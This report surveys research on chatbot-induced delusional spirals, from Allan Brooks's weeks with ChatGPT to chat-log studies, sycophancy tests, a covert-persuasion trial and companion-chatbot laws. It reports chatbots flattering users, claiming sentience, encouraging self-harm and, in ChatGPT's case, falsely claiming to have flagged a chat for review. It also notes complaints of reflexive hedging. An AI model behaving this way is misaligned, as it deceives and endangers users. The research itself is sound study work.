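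### Allan Brooks's three weeks with ChatGPT

In May 2025 Allan Brooks, a recruiter from the Toronto area, asked ChatGPT about the number pi. Over the next three weeks he spent nearly 300 hours talking to the chatbot. Hill and Freedman (2025), in *Chatbots Can Go Into a Delusional Spiral*, reported that he came to believe he had discovered a mathematical theory that could break encryption and make things levitate.

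With Brooks's permission, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, analysed the transcripts, which run to more than a million words. *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (Adler, 2025) describes how the belief spread beyond mathematics. ChatGPT told Brooks that the fate of the world was in his hands and urged him to report critical security flaws to the National Security Agency. It encouraged him to build a tractor beam and a personal energy shield, and treated supposed signals from his future self as evidence that he couldn't die. Brooks contacted cybersecurity agencies and became convinced that he was under surveillance.

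He also asked ChatGPT for a reality check more than fifty times, and it reassured him each time. This reassurance was probably not evidence that his theory was right, since ChatGPT would likely have reassured him about a worthless theory too. When Adler ran some of OpenAI's own classifiers on the transcripts, more than 85% of ChatGPT's messages in one sample of 200 showed unwavering agreement, according to *Ex-OpenAI researcher dissects one of ChatGPT’s delusional spirals*.

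Even a small mistake in weighing such reassurances adds up. Suppose someone starts 1% sure of a theory and treats each reassurance as very weak evidence, multiplying the odds by 1.1. After fifty reassurances, that person is 54% sure, but should still be only 1% sure if the reassurances carry no information.

Brooks escaped with the help of a different chatbot, Google's Gemini. Gemini had taken no part in the earlier conversation, so its opinion was new evidence. When he then asked ChatGPT to report what had happened, it replied that it had sent "multiple critical flags" to OpenAI for human review, which it had no way of doing. In *An ex-OpenAI researcher's study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation* (Nolan, 2025), Adler says the replies were so convincing that he asked OpenAI whether ChatGPT had gained this ability, even though he had worked there for four years. When Brooks wrote to OpenAI's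 support team, the team's first personal reply explained how to change the name ChatGPT called him.

Brooks told Michigan Public (2026) that he had suicidal thoughts afterwards and is now in therapy. He had no earlier history of mental illness. His belief was extreme and false, and it left him worse off. It is less clear whether engagement tuning was to blame. OpenAI had partly rolled back GPT-4o only days before May began, but transcripts don't show what a model's training rewarded.

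### Nineteen chat logs

In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) collected the logs of 19 people whose use of a chatbot had harmed them psychologically, by their own account or their family's. Some answered a public call, and others came through the Human Line Project, a support group for people emotionally harmed by AI. The researchers left out logs that showed no signs of delusion, so their sample can show what delusional conversations contain but not how often conversations become delusional.

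The logs contain 391,562 messages, too many to code by hand. A team that included a psychiatrist read samples and drew up 28 codes, such as "the user endorses a delusion" and "the chatbot claims to be sentient". A language model, Gemini 3 Flash, then read each message with the three before it and scored how well each code fitted, from 0 to 10. For most codes, a score of 7 or more counted as a match.

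The researchers also coded 560 messages themselves, and the model's coding matched their majority view 77.9% of the time. It did worse on some subjects. The researchers checked all 133 messages it flagged for violent thoughts and confirmed only 82.

About 15.5% of the users' messages showed delusional thinking. The chatbot attributed grand significance to the user or their ideas in 37.5% of its messages, and presented itself as sentient in 21.2%. More than 70% of its messages counted as sycophantic, but this category includes restating what the user had just said, which a good listener also does.

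The delusions were often about the chatbot itself. All 19 people wrote at some point as though it were sentient, and about half of the logs contained long discussions of AI sentience. About half also contained invented science, such as faster-than-light travel. Users expressed suicidal thoughts or thoughts of self-harm in 69 messages. The chatbot discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56.4% of these cases, but in 9.9% it encouraged or facilitated self-harm.

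### Why romance predicts longer conversations

Moore and colleagues also looked at which messages come before a lot more conversation. For each code, they fitted a regression that can be written in simplified form as

log(messages still to come) = a + b × (message has the code) + c × (position in the conversation)

A message's position is how far through the conversation it comes, as a share of the whole. The coefficient b is the difference in the outcome between messages with the code and messages without it at the same position. Because the outcome is a logarithm, a b of 0.7 means about twice as many messages still to come. Messages expressing romantic interest, from either the user or the chatbot, predicted more than twice as much further conversation.

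The number of messages still to come is the conversation's total length multiplied by the share that remains. At the halfway point, a conversation of 200 messages has 100 left and one of 20 has 10 left. Comparing messages at the same relative position therefore mostly compares long conversations with short ones. If people in love with a chatbot talk to it for longer, its romantic messages will predict more conversation even if no single message persuades anybody to stay.

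The chatbot also often followed the user's lead. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely as usual to express it within the next three messages, and 3.9 times as likely to claim or imply sentience. A language model that continues a conversation in the same tone would do this even without a reward for longer conversations. Moore and colleagues write that such topics could "promote or result from" heavy use.

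Even if romantic replies keep people talking, that would not show that the chatbot was optimised for longer conversations. The model could have learned to write affectionately from novels, or from raters who preferred warm replies.

### Who influences whom

A user and a chatbot could drive each other towards a delusion, or the chatbot could merely echo a user who would have become deluded anyway. Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, tried to distinguish these possibilities using nearly the same logs. A language model judged whether each message endorsed a delusion, and labelled 15.3% of the users' messages and 28.6% of the chatbots' as doing so. The researchers built a statistical model that predicts each message's label from the messages before it.

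The model assumes a hidden state, made up of running totals that nobody can observe directly. Each delusional message adds to a total, which then shrinks by a fixed proportion every turn. If new delusional messages arrive faster than the effect of old ones fades, the total builds up. For the user's next message, the prediction is

log-odds(delusional) = α + β₁ × (total from the chatbot's messages) + β₂ × (total from the user's own messages)

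A similar equation describes the chatbot's messages, so there are four paths of influence. The researchers estimated the strength of each path and its half-life, the number of turns it takes for half the effect of a message to disappear. The odds in this table follow from their estimates for an average participant.

| Influence | Effect of one delusional message on the odds that the next one is delusional | Half-life in turns | Typical effect on the odds across the logs |
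|---|---|---|---|
| User on chatbot | × 3.5 | 0.46 | × 1.3 |
| Chatbot on user | × 1.7 | 0.81 | × 1.5 |
| User on own later messages | × 2.1 | 2.40 | × 1.5 |
| Chatbot on its own later messages | × 2.6 | 2.52 | × 3.0 |

The user's effect on the chatbot is the strongest at first, but it fades almost at once. The chatbot's effect on the user starts weaker but is the larger of the two by the third turn. Over a whole conversation, the strongest influence is the effect of the chatbot's earlier messages on its later ones. This requires no intention, because a language model writes each reply as a continuation of a text that includes its own previous replies.

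In the model, an average chatbot message has about a 7% chance of endorsing a delusion if nothing delusional has come before. That chance rises to about 17% after one delusional message from the chatbot and about 60% after five in a row, even without counting anything the user writes. The effect on the user is much smaller. Five delusional chatbot messages in a row raise the chance that the user's next message is delusional from about 5% to 11%.

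These results suggest that consistency contributes to delusional spirals at least as much as sycophancy, the usual explanation, because a chatbot that has endorsed a theory tends to go on endorsing it. That may be why Brooks got a different answer from Gemini, which had no earlier endorsements to be consistent with.

To test whether the chatbot influenced users, Mehta and colleagues removed that influence from the model and fitted it again. The new version predicted the labels significantly worse. The chatbot's messages therefore help to predict the user's next message even when the user's own history is known, a relationship statisticians call Granger causality. This does not prove causation. If a user became manic overnight, for example, both sides of the conversation could turn delusional in the morning, with the chatbot slightly ahead because it endorses ideas more readily.

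The labels are another weakness. The labelling model's input included the three preceding messages, so a delusional reply from the chatbot might have made it more likely to label the user's next message as delusional. That would make neighbouring messages appear to influence each other. About a third of the user messages it labelled delusional were not delusional according to most human raters, and the statistical model treats every label as correct.

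Dohnány and colleagues simulated 300 conversations in which one copy of GPT-4o-mini played a user with some degree of paranoia and another played the chatbot. They found that the simulated user and the chatbot influenced each other, but the study did not involve real people.

### Conversations with simulated Reddit users

The largest study of this kind is *AI Psychosis* (Shimgekar, Gunda and colleagues, 2026), which produced 3,500 conversations without any live users. The researchers started with Reddit posts from April 2019, before ChatGPT existed, and chose 1,166 people who had posted at least a hundred times in communities about experiences such as paranoia, hearing voices and feeling unreal. The comparison group had posted about subjects such as cooking or engineering and never in the mental health communities. The researchers matched the two groups on posting volume, writing style and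 subject matter.

To simulate each person, the researchers gave GPT-5-nano, a small language model, five of the person's posts and told it to reply in the same style. Each simulated user then talked for 34 turns with GPT-5 or with a small open model from the Llama or Qwen family. A classifier scored every turn from 0 to 1 for how much the language resembled posts from the first set of communities. It agreed with human annotators 76% of the time.

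| Chatbot | Average score, delusion-related posters | Change per turn | Average score, other posters | Change per turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.75 | +0.021 | 0.37 | −0.013 |
| Llama | 0.72 | +0.018 | 0.38 | −0.014 |
| Qwen | 0.74 | +0.020 | 0.37 | −0.012 |

The headline result is an average increase of 233% in delusion-related language over the comparison group. This figure presumably describes the groups' trends, because their average scores differ by a factor of only about two. A percentage comparison of these trends is hard to interpret because one group's scores rose while the other's fell. The figure doesn't mean that conversations ended with more than three times as much delusion-related language as they began with.

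Scores rose most in conversations about whether reality is fake or a simulation. The chatbots often treated this as an open question, with replies such as "it can be difficult to fully prove what is real". Such a reply could reinforce a user's existing fear that the world is unreal, even though it would be defensible in a philosophy seminar.

Shimgekar and colleagues also tested whether a chatbot could adapt its replies to warning signs. At each turn, they gave the chatbot the score of the user's latest message. The trend reversed for all three chatbots, with scores falling by 0.017 to 0.019 per turn. The chatbots became more cautious and stopped elaborating on the user's premises.

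This test is the study's best evidence that the replies matter, because the simulated users were of the same kind and only the chatbot's information changed. The comparison between the two groups can't show this, since a simulated user who imitates five posts about paranoia might drift further into the subject with any conversation partner. But the score measures language, so a reply that changes the subject could lower it without changing any belief. Many of the original posts also describe feeling detached or unreal, which is different from believing something false. The researchers call their conversations stress tests and make no clinical claims.

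### Eight weeks of covert argument

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, studied real people over a long period. They built a chatbot platform with web search and voice modes, much like commercial ones, and recruited registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota. Participants first used it for four weeks to get used to it. The researchers then randomly assigned 3,160 of them to three groups:

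- One group used a chatbot with a hidden instruction to argue against their existing view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everybody, whenever a conversation offered a natural opening.
- One group used the same chatbot without the instruction.
- One group also used the unmodified chatbot, but had a single openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

Eight weeks of covert argument moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while the open conversation moved them by 0.36, about ten times as much. In a vote on paying everyone $1,500 a month, these effects would be equivalent to shifts of 1 and 21 percentage points. The smaller estimate is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.6 to 3.7 points. Weekly surveys showed no sign that the effect of covert argument was building up.

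The effect was small partly because basic income seldom came up. After five weeks, only a third of the first group had seen it mentioned. The researchers then added an economic news story and suggested topics to everyone's home page, but 40% of the group still never encountered basic income. The chatbot raised it in only about 3.4% of conversations.

The other reason is that a passing mention persuades few people. Among people who did hear the chatbot's argument, the estimated effect was 0.068 standard deviations, still less than a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. In a typical conversation where basic income came up, 54 words were about it, compared with 212 in the open conversation. People whose usual topics gave the chatbot many chances to raise basic income heard the argument more than twice as often as people whose topics gave it few, but their views shifted no more.

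The trial is good evidence against the common fear that a company could change many people's politics by slipping small remarks into ordinary conversations. It is much weaker evidence about delusional spirals. Participants whom the chatbot tried to win over to basic income had an average of three conversations that mentioned it, so they probably read fewer than 200 words on the subject in eight weeks. Brooks spent hundreds of hours on his theory while ChatGPT agreed with him. The chatbot in the trial always argued against the user's view, so the trial couldn't test whether weeks of agreement make a view more extreme.

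Velez and colleagues did not optimise for engagement either. They paid participants to have at least ten conversations a week, so the amount of use is weak evidence of what people would have chosen. But the group with the covert instruction was slightly less willing to keep using the platform or recommend it to a friend. Tuning for return visits would therefore tend to discourage this kind of persuasion, unless the arguments agreed with what users already thought.

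### How long a change lasts

During the four-week introduction to their platform, Velez and colleagues paid participants to discuss social media with a chatbot that either praised it or gave a balanced account. Praise shifted attitudes by 0.168 standard deviations, of which 0.101 remained three weeks later. Even then, the effect of this one conversation was larger than the effect of covert remarks about basic income at the end of eight weeks.

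*AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* tested conversations with an AI that was instructed to strengthen people's political views, weaken them, or talk about something other than politics. The conversations made people less confident in their views on subjects such as housing and immigration for up to 21 days. The researchers found no evidence that the AI could strengthen views, even when instructed to. Rathje's group found that validation made people slightly more certain, but they measured this immediately after the conversation.

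These experiments show that the effects of a conversation can last, but not that the effects of many conversations add up. Testing that would take a trial in which people spend weeks with a chatbot that agrees with them on something they care about, while researchers measure their beliefs along the way. No such trial seems to exist. Mehta and colleagues point out that deliberately drawing people into long delusional episodes would be unethical, but a trial could use a harmless subject, such as how good the participant's business idea is.

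### Who ends up in the logs

The chat logs can't show how risky long conversations are, because they come from people who were already harmed and sought help or answered a call for volunteers. Someone who spent 300 hours discussing mathematics with ChatGPT and learned from it would have no reason to contact a support group.

In *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use*, Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues (2026) coded a larger but similarly selected sample of 185 reports of harm submitted to the Human Line Project between August 2025 and February 2026. About half came from people close to the person affected. The researchers found delusional beliefs in 102 reports, and in 50 of those the chatbot had validated the beliefs. Nearly a third of the 185 mentioned an earlier psychiatric diagnosis. The true share could be higher, because 55% of people writing about themselves mentioned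 one, compared with 9% of those writing about somebody else.

Vulnerable people may also talk to chatbots for longer, in which case the illness would cause the long conversations. Wong, in *The Chatbot-Delusion Crisis*, cites a lawsuit over a manic user who allegedly received 1,460 replies from ChatGPT in 48 hours, or about one every two minutes. Mania can keep people awake and talkative even without a chatbot. Dohnány and colleagues note that people with psychiatric diagnoses are more often isolated and lonely, which also leads to longer and more frequent use.

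Reverse causation of this kind can produce a strong correlation. Suppose that 1,000 of 100,000 chatbot users become manic for reasons unrelated to the chatbot, and 60% of them start talking to it for hours every day, compared with 1% of everyone else. Of the resulting 1,590 heavy users, 600 (38%) are manic, compared with 0.4% of other users. Heavy users are therefore more than ninety times as likely to be manic, even though the chatbot didn't cause any of the mania.

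Illness could lengthen conversations, and long conversations could also make the illness worse. Illness alone doesn't easily explain cases like Brooks's. He had no history of it, and a second opinion helped end his belief, whereas psychiatrists define delusions as fixed beliefs that contrary evidence doesn't change. Chandra and colleagues simulated a trusting user who reasons fairly well from evidence that the chatbot has slanted, and Brooks may have been closer to that user.

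The timing of the cases is also weak evidence that the chatbot played a part. Of the 86 reports to the Human Line Project that gave a starting date, most placed it between April and September 2025. OpenAI released its sycophantic update to GPT-4o in April, the same month that ChatGPT began to draw on earlier chats. But more people were using chatbots every month, as Morrin and colleagues acknowledge. The reporting form also opened that August, and people may be more likely to report something recent.

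### How common such cases are

Nobody has a reliable estimate of how many people have become deluded because of a chatbot. In October 2025, Nolan cited researchers who had found at least 17 reported cases. Moore and colleagues mention a review of psychiatrists' case notes that identified 38 patients whom a chatbot may have harmed. These counts depend on who came forward and what their doctors asked, so the true number could be much larger. Some of the counted cases may also have had other causes.

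OpenAI, which can search its own logs, estimated in October 2025 that about 0.07% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week show possible signs of psychosis or mania. Morrin and colleagues put the number of weekly users at 900 million, so this would be about 630,000 people a week.

That figure includes users who show signs of psychosis or mania whether or not ChatGPT caused them. Many people with these conditions use ChatGPT as they use any other product, and some presumably ask it for help. The number of cases it causes depends on how many of these people would have had the same symptoms without it. If 0.06% of users would have shown signs anyway, ChatGPT would account for about 90,000 of the 630,000, and if 0.07% would have, it would account for none.

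Detection is also difficult because the condition is so rare. A system that wrongly flagged one healthy user in a thousand would produce more false alarms than the total number of affected users OpenAI estimates. It would also miss people whose messages sound calm, such as someone who has become certain of a false theory of physics but writes about it soberly.

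## What reduces the effect

Allan Brooks's delusion ended after he consulted a second chatbot, but other users may not think to do this until it is too late. Companies can also change what they reward, how their chatbots reply and how long a conversation lasts, and governments can require some of these changes. Researchers have tested several of these remedies, but mostly by examining chatbots' replies, not what people believe afterwards.

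### Changing what the company rewards

In Chai's thirty-day test, rewarding replies that users accepted brought back more users than rewarding replies that kept them typing. This suggests that a company could stop rewarding long conversations without losing its users. But users may accept a reply because it flatters them, and OpenAI's trouble with thumbs-up ratings suggests that replacing one measure of approval with another can make things worse.

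A company could reward longer-term benefit by asking users to rate answers later. Someone who asks which phone to buy can't judge the answer well that day, but a month later she knows whether the phone works at home. Many users would ignore the question, which is partly why the makers of Ash counted return visits instead. Delayed ratings would also fail to catch some false beliefs, since a man with a worthless theory of physics may be just as pleased with it after a month. No published trial seems to have trained a chatbot on delayed ratings and then measured what its users believed.

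Charging users money has a clearer justification in theory. Hébert and Zhong's platform profits from attention and leaves the phone buyer with no net gain. If it charged a flat fee per visit instead, it could charge the most by making the visit as valuable to her as possible, so it would give her exactly the information she would have chosen, in about seven minutes instead of 25. She wouldn't waste the extra time, though she might still gain nothing, because a company without rivals could charge the full value of the visit, whereas competition would lower the fee.

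The effect of charging users instead of showing adverts depends on the kind of fee. A charge per message would again give the company a reason to prolong conversations, and a monthly subscription gives it a reason to encourage return visits, which flattery can also produce. People who can't pay would presumably be left with the chatbots that carry adverts.

### Replies that hold up under pressure

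A company can also train its chatbot to keep disagreeing with a user who is wrong. *AI chatbots can flip-flop on false claims when users keep repeating them* (Hedrih, 2026) describes a study in which researchers repeated the same false statement throughout a conversation. Depending on the model, between 0.08% and 12.3% of replies affirmed it. Some models switched unpredictably between accepting and rejecting it.

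*Measuring LLM Sycophancy under Sustained Multi-Turn Pressure* (Huang, 2026) used a language model to play a mistaken user who adapted its challenges to each reply for up to 25 turns. All seven models tested gave in more often as the conversation got longer. They also gave in more often to adaptive challenges than to scripts written in advance, and emotional appeals were the tactic most associated with giving in.

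Some of that increase could come simply from the number of turns. If a model has a 2% chance of giving in at each turn, the chance that it gives in at least once is about 10% over five turns and 40% over 25, even though the chance at each turn stays the same. The cumulative chance still matters because a user may stop arguing as soon as she gets the answer she wanted.

Huang could read the written reasoning of some models, and it often still contained the correct position when the reply conceded the point. Giving such a model more knowledge would therefore not be enough to stop it from conceding.

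Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the only model that consistently de-escalated when the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which studies extremism, tested ten chatbots. Its analysts posed as users drawn to antisemitism, misogyny or hostility to migrants and held 180 conversations of up to ten exchanges, according to Tech and Social Cohesion's *Inside the Chatbot Extremism Loop*. The average risk score of the mainstream models rose from 1.6 at the start to 2.1 at the end. Nomi, a companion chatbot, ended one conversation with "I will no longer defend feminism".

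Longer conversations don't have to be riskier. *“AI Psychosis” in Context* (2026) examines how a conversation's history affects replies to delusional beliefs. According to a summary on Slashdot, the two safest of the five models tested, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, became more cautious as the chats went on, while Grok 4.1 Fast and Gemini 3 Pro did worst. Luke Nicholls, one of the researchers, told 404 Media that this progress is "evidence for technological feasibility", and that it is reasonable to expect better from companies that lag behind. The makers of these models have all released newer ones since, so the ranking may have changed.

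Blunter chatbots are also at a commercial disadvantage, because people in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues were more willing to return to the sycophantic one. Training models to be less sycophantic can also go too far. Horn (2026), in *Performative faux-sophisticated hedging and minor reflexive disagreeableness in frontier models*, complains that models from OpenAI and Anthropic add caveats or small disagreements even when the right answer is a plain yes or no, and wonders whether avoiding sycophancy is the cause. This is one user's impression, but if a model objects whatever the user says, its objections are no more informative than constant agreement.

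### Showing opposing views

A chatbot can avoid taking the user's side by presenting several sides of an issue. Researchers at Dutch universities built one called Infobot, which offers eight news headlines about climate change and summarises the articles a user picks. Four of the articles support climate action and four oppose it, two of which describe a secret plot. In *Investigating perceived trust and utility of balanced news chatbots*, Dubey, Ketelaar and colleagues (2026) expected people who believe in conspiracy theories to distrust Infobot.

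In the first study, of 177 Americans, people with strong conspiracy beliefs trusted the chatbot Infobot more than people with weak ones did (5.48 against 4.39 out of 7). They were also keener to use it again (5.86 against 4.05). However, the two groups didn't differ in whether they thought humans had caused global warming, so the mainstream articles may not have challenged the believers much. A second study selected 58 people by their beliefs about climate conspiracies, and the believers again trusted Infobot more (5.54 against 4.54).

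People can trust a balanced source without learning from it. In the first study, both groups chose a similar mix of articles, but the believers spent less time on three of the four mainstream ones, averaging 13 seconds on one of them compared with 30 for the other group. They also hurried through one of the alternative articles. Dubey and colleagues didn't measure whether anyone's beliefs changed, and each person used Infobot only once. The researchers also excluded anyone who read fewer than four summaries, so the ratings leave out people who gave up on Infobot.

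Showing equal numbers of articles for each viewpoint can also mislead. Lead author Shreya Dubey told Dolan (*News chatbots that present multiple viewpoints tend to earn the trust of conspiracy believers*, 2026) that this design risks false equivalence, since scientists don't seriously dispute climate change. The feature that made Infobot appealing could "end up legitimising misinformation".

Strict balance can remove a lot of information. In the flu-shot example, where the shot is safe, an undecided user who sees twenty headlines picked at random typically ends up thinking there is a 16% chance that it is dangerous. If a chatbot always sends her ten alarming and ten reassuring headlines, she stays at 50%. She learns nothing from that mixture because it would be the same if the shot were dangerous. To be informative, a chatbot has to show opposing views in proportion to the evidence for them,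 which could lose it some of the trust that Infobot earned.

### Corrections that wear off

An instruction to be honest can work for a few turns and then stop working. Luthra (2026), in *Models Can Critique Delusions in Isolation but Revert to Affirming Them in Conversation*, tested this with simulated users who made delusional claims to Claude Haiku 5.5, DeepSeek V4-Flash and a Qwen model. Luthra tried three ways of interrupting the conversation:

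- telling the model to be honest, at the fourth turn
- telling the model that its replies had made the user more confident
- asking the model to assess its own behaviour.

Each intervention made the model push back explicitly on the claims. But when the simulated user returned to the original subject, the model was affirming them again within a few turns. When Luthra showed the model the same claims outside the conversation, it criticised them correctly.

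Luthra's best explanation is that the model's earlier affirmations outweigh a brief correction. The experiment didn't test this, and most of the interventions were run only on Haiku 5.5. But the explanation fits Mehta and colleagues' estimates from real chat logs. In their statistical model, a chatbot that has just endorsed a delusion five times in a row has about a 60% chance of doing so again. One sensible reply lowers that chance to about 42%, but it rises to about 72% if the user then returns to the delusion. The statistical model treats a correction like any other message that doesn't endorse the delusion, so the effect of a forceful correction might last longer than estimated.

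If the chatbot's own earlier messages are the problem, a company could repeat the correction throughout the conversation, or the user could start a new one. A new conversation removes the earlier endorsements unless the chatbot brings them back from memory. Turning memory off could also reduce flattery, since Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that showing models a profile of the user raised inappropriate agreement by 7 points. But users would then have to explain themselves again each time, which is inconvenient in the middle of a long project.

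### Breaks and time limits

Break reminders prompt users to pause but don't change how the chatbot responds. They wouldn't affect a rational phone buyer who has as much reason to continue after twenty minutes as she had at the start. They might help someone who has lost track of time. No published trial appears to have tested whether they change what people believe.

Time limits are stricter than reminders. A one-hour limit would end only about 9% of the phone buyer's visits, but limits have much more effect on extreme use. During Brooks's three weeks with ChatGPT, a reminder every three hours would have interrupted him at most a hundred times, whereas a limit of two hours a day would have kept his total to 42 hours instead of nearly 300. He could still have continued with another company's chatbot. A limit also restricts a student who is using the time well, and could cut off a person in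 distress.

### What users can do

Warnings help only in some cases. Chandra and colleagues' simulated users did much better when they knew that the chatbot might flatter them, but the phone buyer gains nothing even though she already understands her platform.

A user can also keep her opinion to herself. Chandra and colleagues' factual chatbot selects headlines to match whatever view she states. If the flu shot is safe, the chatbot sends an alarming headline 64% of the time when she voices doubts and 16% of the time when she calls the shot safe. If she picks which view to state at random each time, regardless of what she thinks, the average is 40%. An impartial chatbot would send alarming headlines at the same rate, so her risk of a spiral is no higher than with an impartial one. In practice, she could ask "what is the evidence on flu shots?" instead of saying that she is worried. This doesn't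 work against a chatbot that invents headlines, because they provide no evidence about the shot whichever view she states.

Independent sources help in both cases, but a user may need a lot of them. With a fully sycophantic chatbot, there is a tipping point beyond which most of the headlines she hears support her false belief. The table shows how this point moves if she also reads impartial headlines elsewhere.

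| Impartial headlines for each one from the chatbot | Tipping point, factual chatbot | Tipping point, fabricating chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 71% sure | 50% sure |
| 1 | 92% sure | 60% sure |
| 2 | None | 70% sure |
| 5 | None | None |

These figures apply only if she chooses her other sources without regard to what she already thinks. Those sources offer less protection if the chatbot recommends them or if she searches for articles that support its claims.

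### What the law requires

By September 2026, twelve American states had passed laws on companion chatbots. *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) reports that the laws in New York, California and Hawaii were in force and that the other nine take effect in 2027. All twelve require companies to tell users that they are talking to an AI. Ten add protections for minors, which generally include reasonable measures to prevent chatbots from manipulating them into engaging more, for example with points or rewards.

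New York's existing law requires chatbots to disclose that they are AI at least once a day and in chats that last more than three hours, according to the New York State Senate. This disclosure doesn't correct the mistake that matters here, because Brooks already knew that ChatGPT was an AI. His mistake was not realising that it would reassure him about almost anything.

California has passed two laws on chatbots. The first, SB 243, has been in force since 1 January 2026 and requires a break reminder every three hours if the company knows that the user is a minor (Eichen and Leong, *Adam's Law*, 2026). The second, Adam's Law, replaces the rules for minors with stricter ones, most of which start on 1 July 2027. Unless a parent changes the settings, it will limit children to an hour per session and two hours a day, with notifications and memory of past conversations turned off (text reproduced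 in GovBuddy, *SB 1119*, 2026).

*New York Told Chatbots to Stop Pretending to Care* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that New York's governor signed a second law on 28 October 2026. The law covers general-purpose chatbots as well as companion chatbots.

| Law | In force | Main users covered | Rules on engagement and disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York's first law | Yes | Everyone | Reminder that the chatbot isn't human, daily and in chats of over three hours |
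| California, SB 243 | Since January 2026 | Everyone for AI disclosure, known minors for breaks | Notice if a user could mistake the chatbot for a human; break reminder every three hours |
| New York's second law | From January 2027 | Minors | No flattery or sycophancy; no reuse of personal matters from earlier sessions |
| California, Adam's Law | Mostly from July 2027 | Minors | Time limits; memory off by default; measures against excessive flattery and discouraging breaks |

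California's rule on memory lets a chatbot keep information that it needs for a child's safety. New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026) has no such exception, and its rule covers health information that the user gave more than twelve hours earlier. Read literally, it would stop a chatbot from taking a teenager's nut allergy into account when suggesting a recipe the next day.

Legislators have found it harder to regulate engagement itself. According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, an early version of SB 243 would have required reasonable steps to stop a companion chatbot from "encouraging increased engagement, usage, or response rates". Eichen and Leong don't list this among the final law's requirements. Another draft considered by the Assembly defined a reply as sycophantic if it validated the user's wishes and its main purpose or effect was to optimise engagement.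 Proving that a reply met this definition would probably require a company's internal tests. New York's second law forbids optimising engagement only where this overrides the chatbot's safety guardrails, so it wouldn't stop a chatbot from offering a teaser about raking a yard.

In California, Adam's Law targets "excessive praise or flattery", which anyone can see in a transcript. But in experiments by Rathje and colleagues, the chatbots' choice of facts changed people's attitudes, while their validation mainly made the conversation enjoyable. A chatbot that gave a teenager only the facts on her side, without flattering her, could comply with the law and still make her views more extreme. New York's law bans both sycophancy and flattery but defines neither.

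Adults get much less protection than children, though the new laws in California and New York could affect them too. In California, a company that doesn't determine its users' ages must apply most of the protections for children to everyone. In New York, a company must treat users as minors until it has established that they are adults.

Brinsa reports that the memo accompanying New York's bill describes chatbots that simulate sadness when young users leave, to make them feel guilty and keep them talking. The law's ban on emotional appeals covers this tactic. In De Freitas and colleagues' experiment, however, people stayed longest when the chatbot hinted that it had one more thing to say. New York's ban may not cover that hint, but California's rule against discouraging breaks might.
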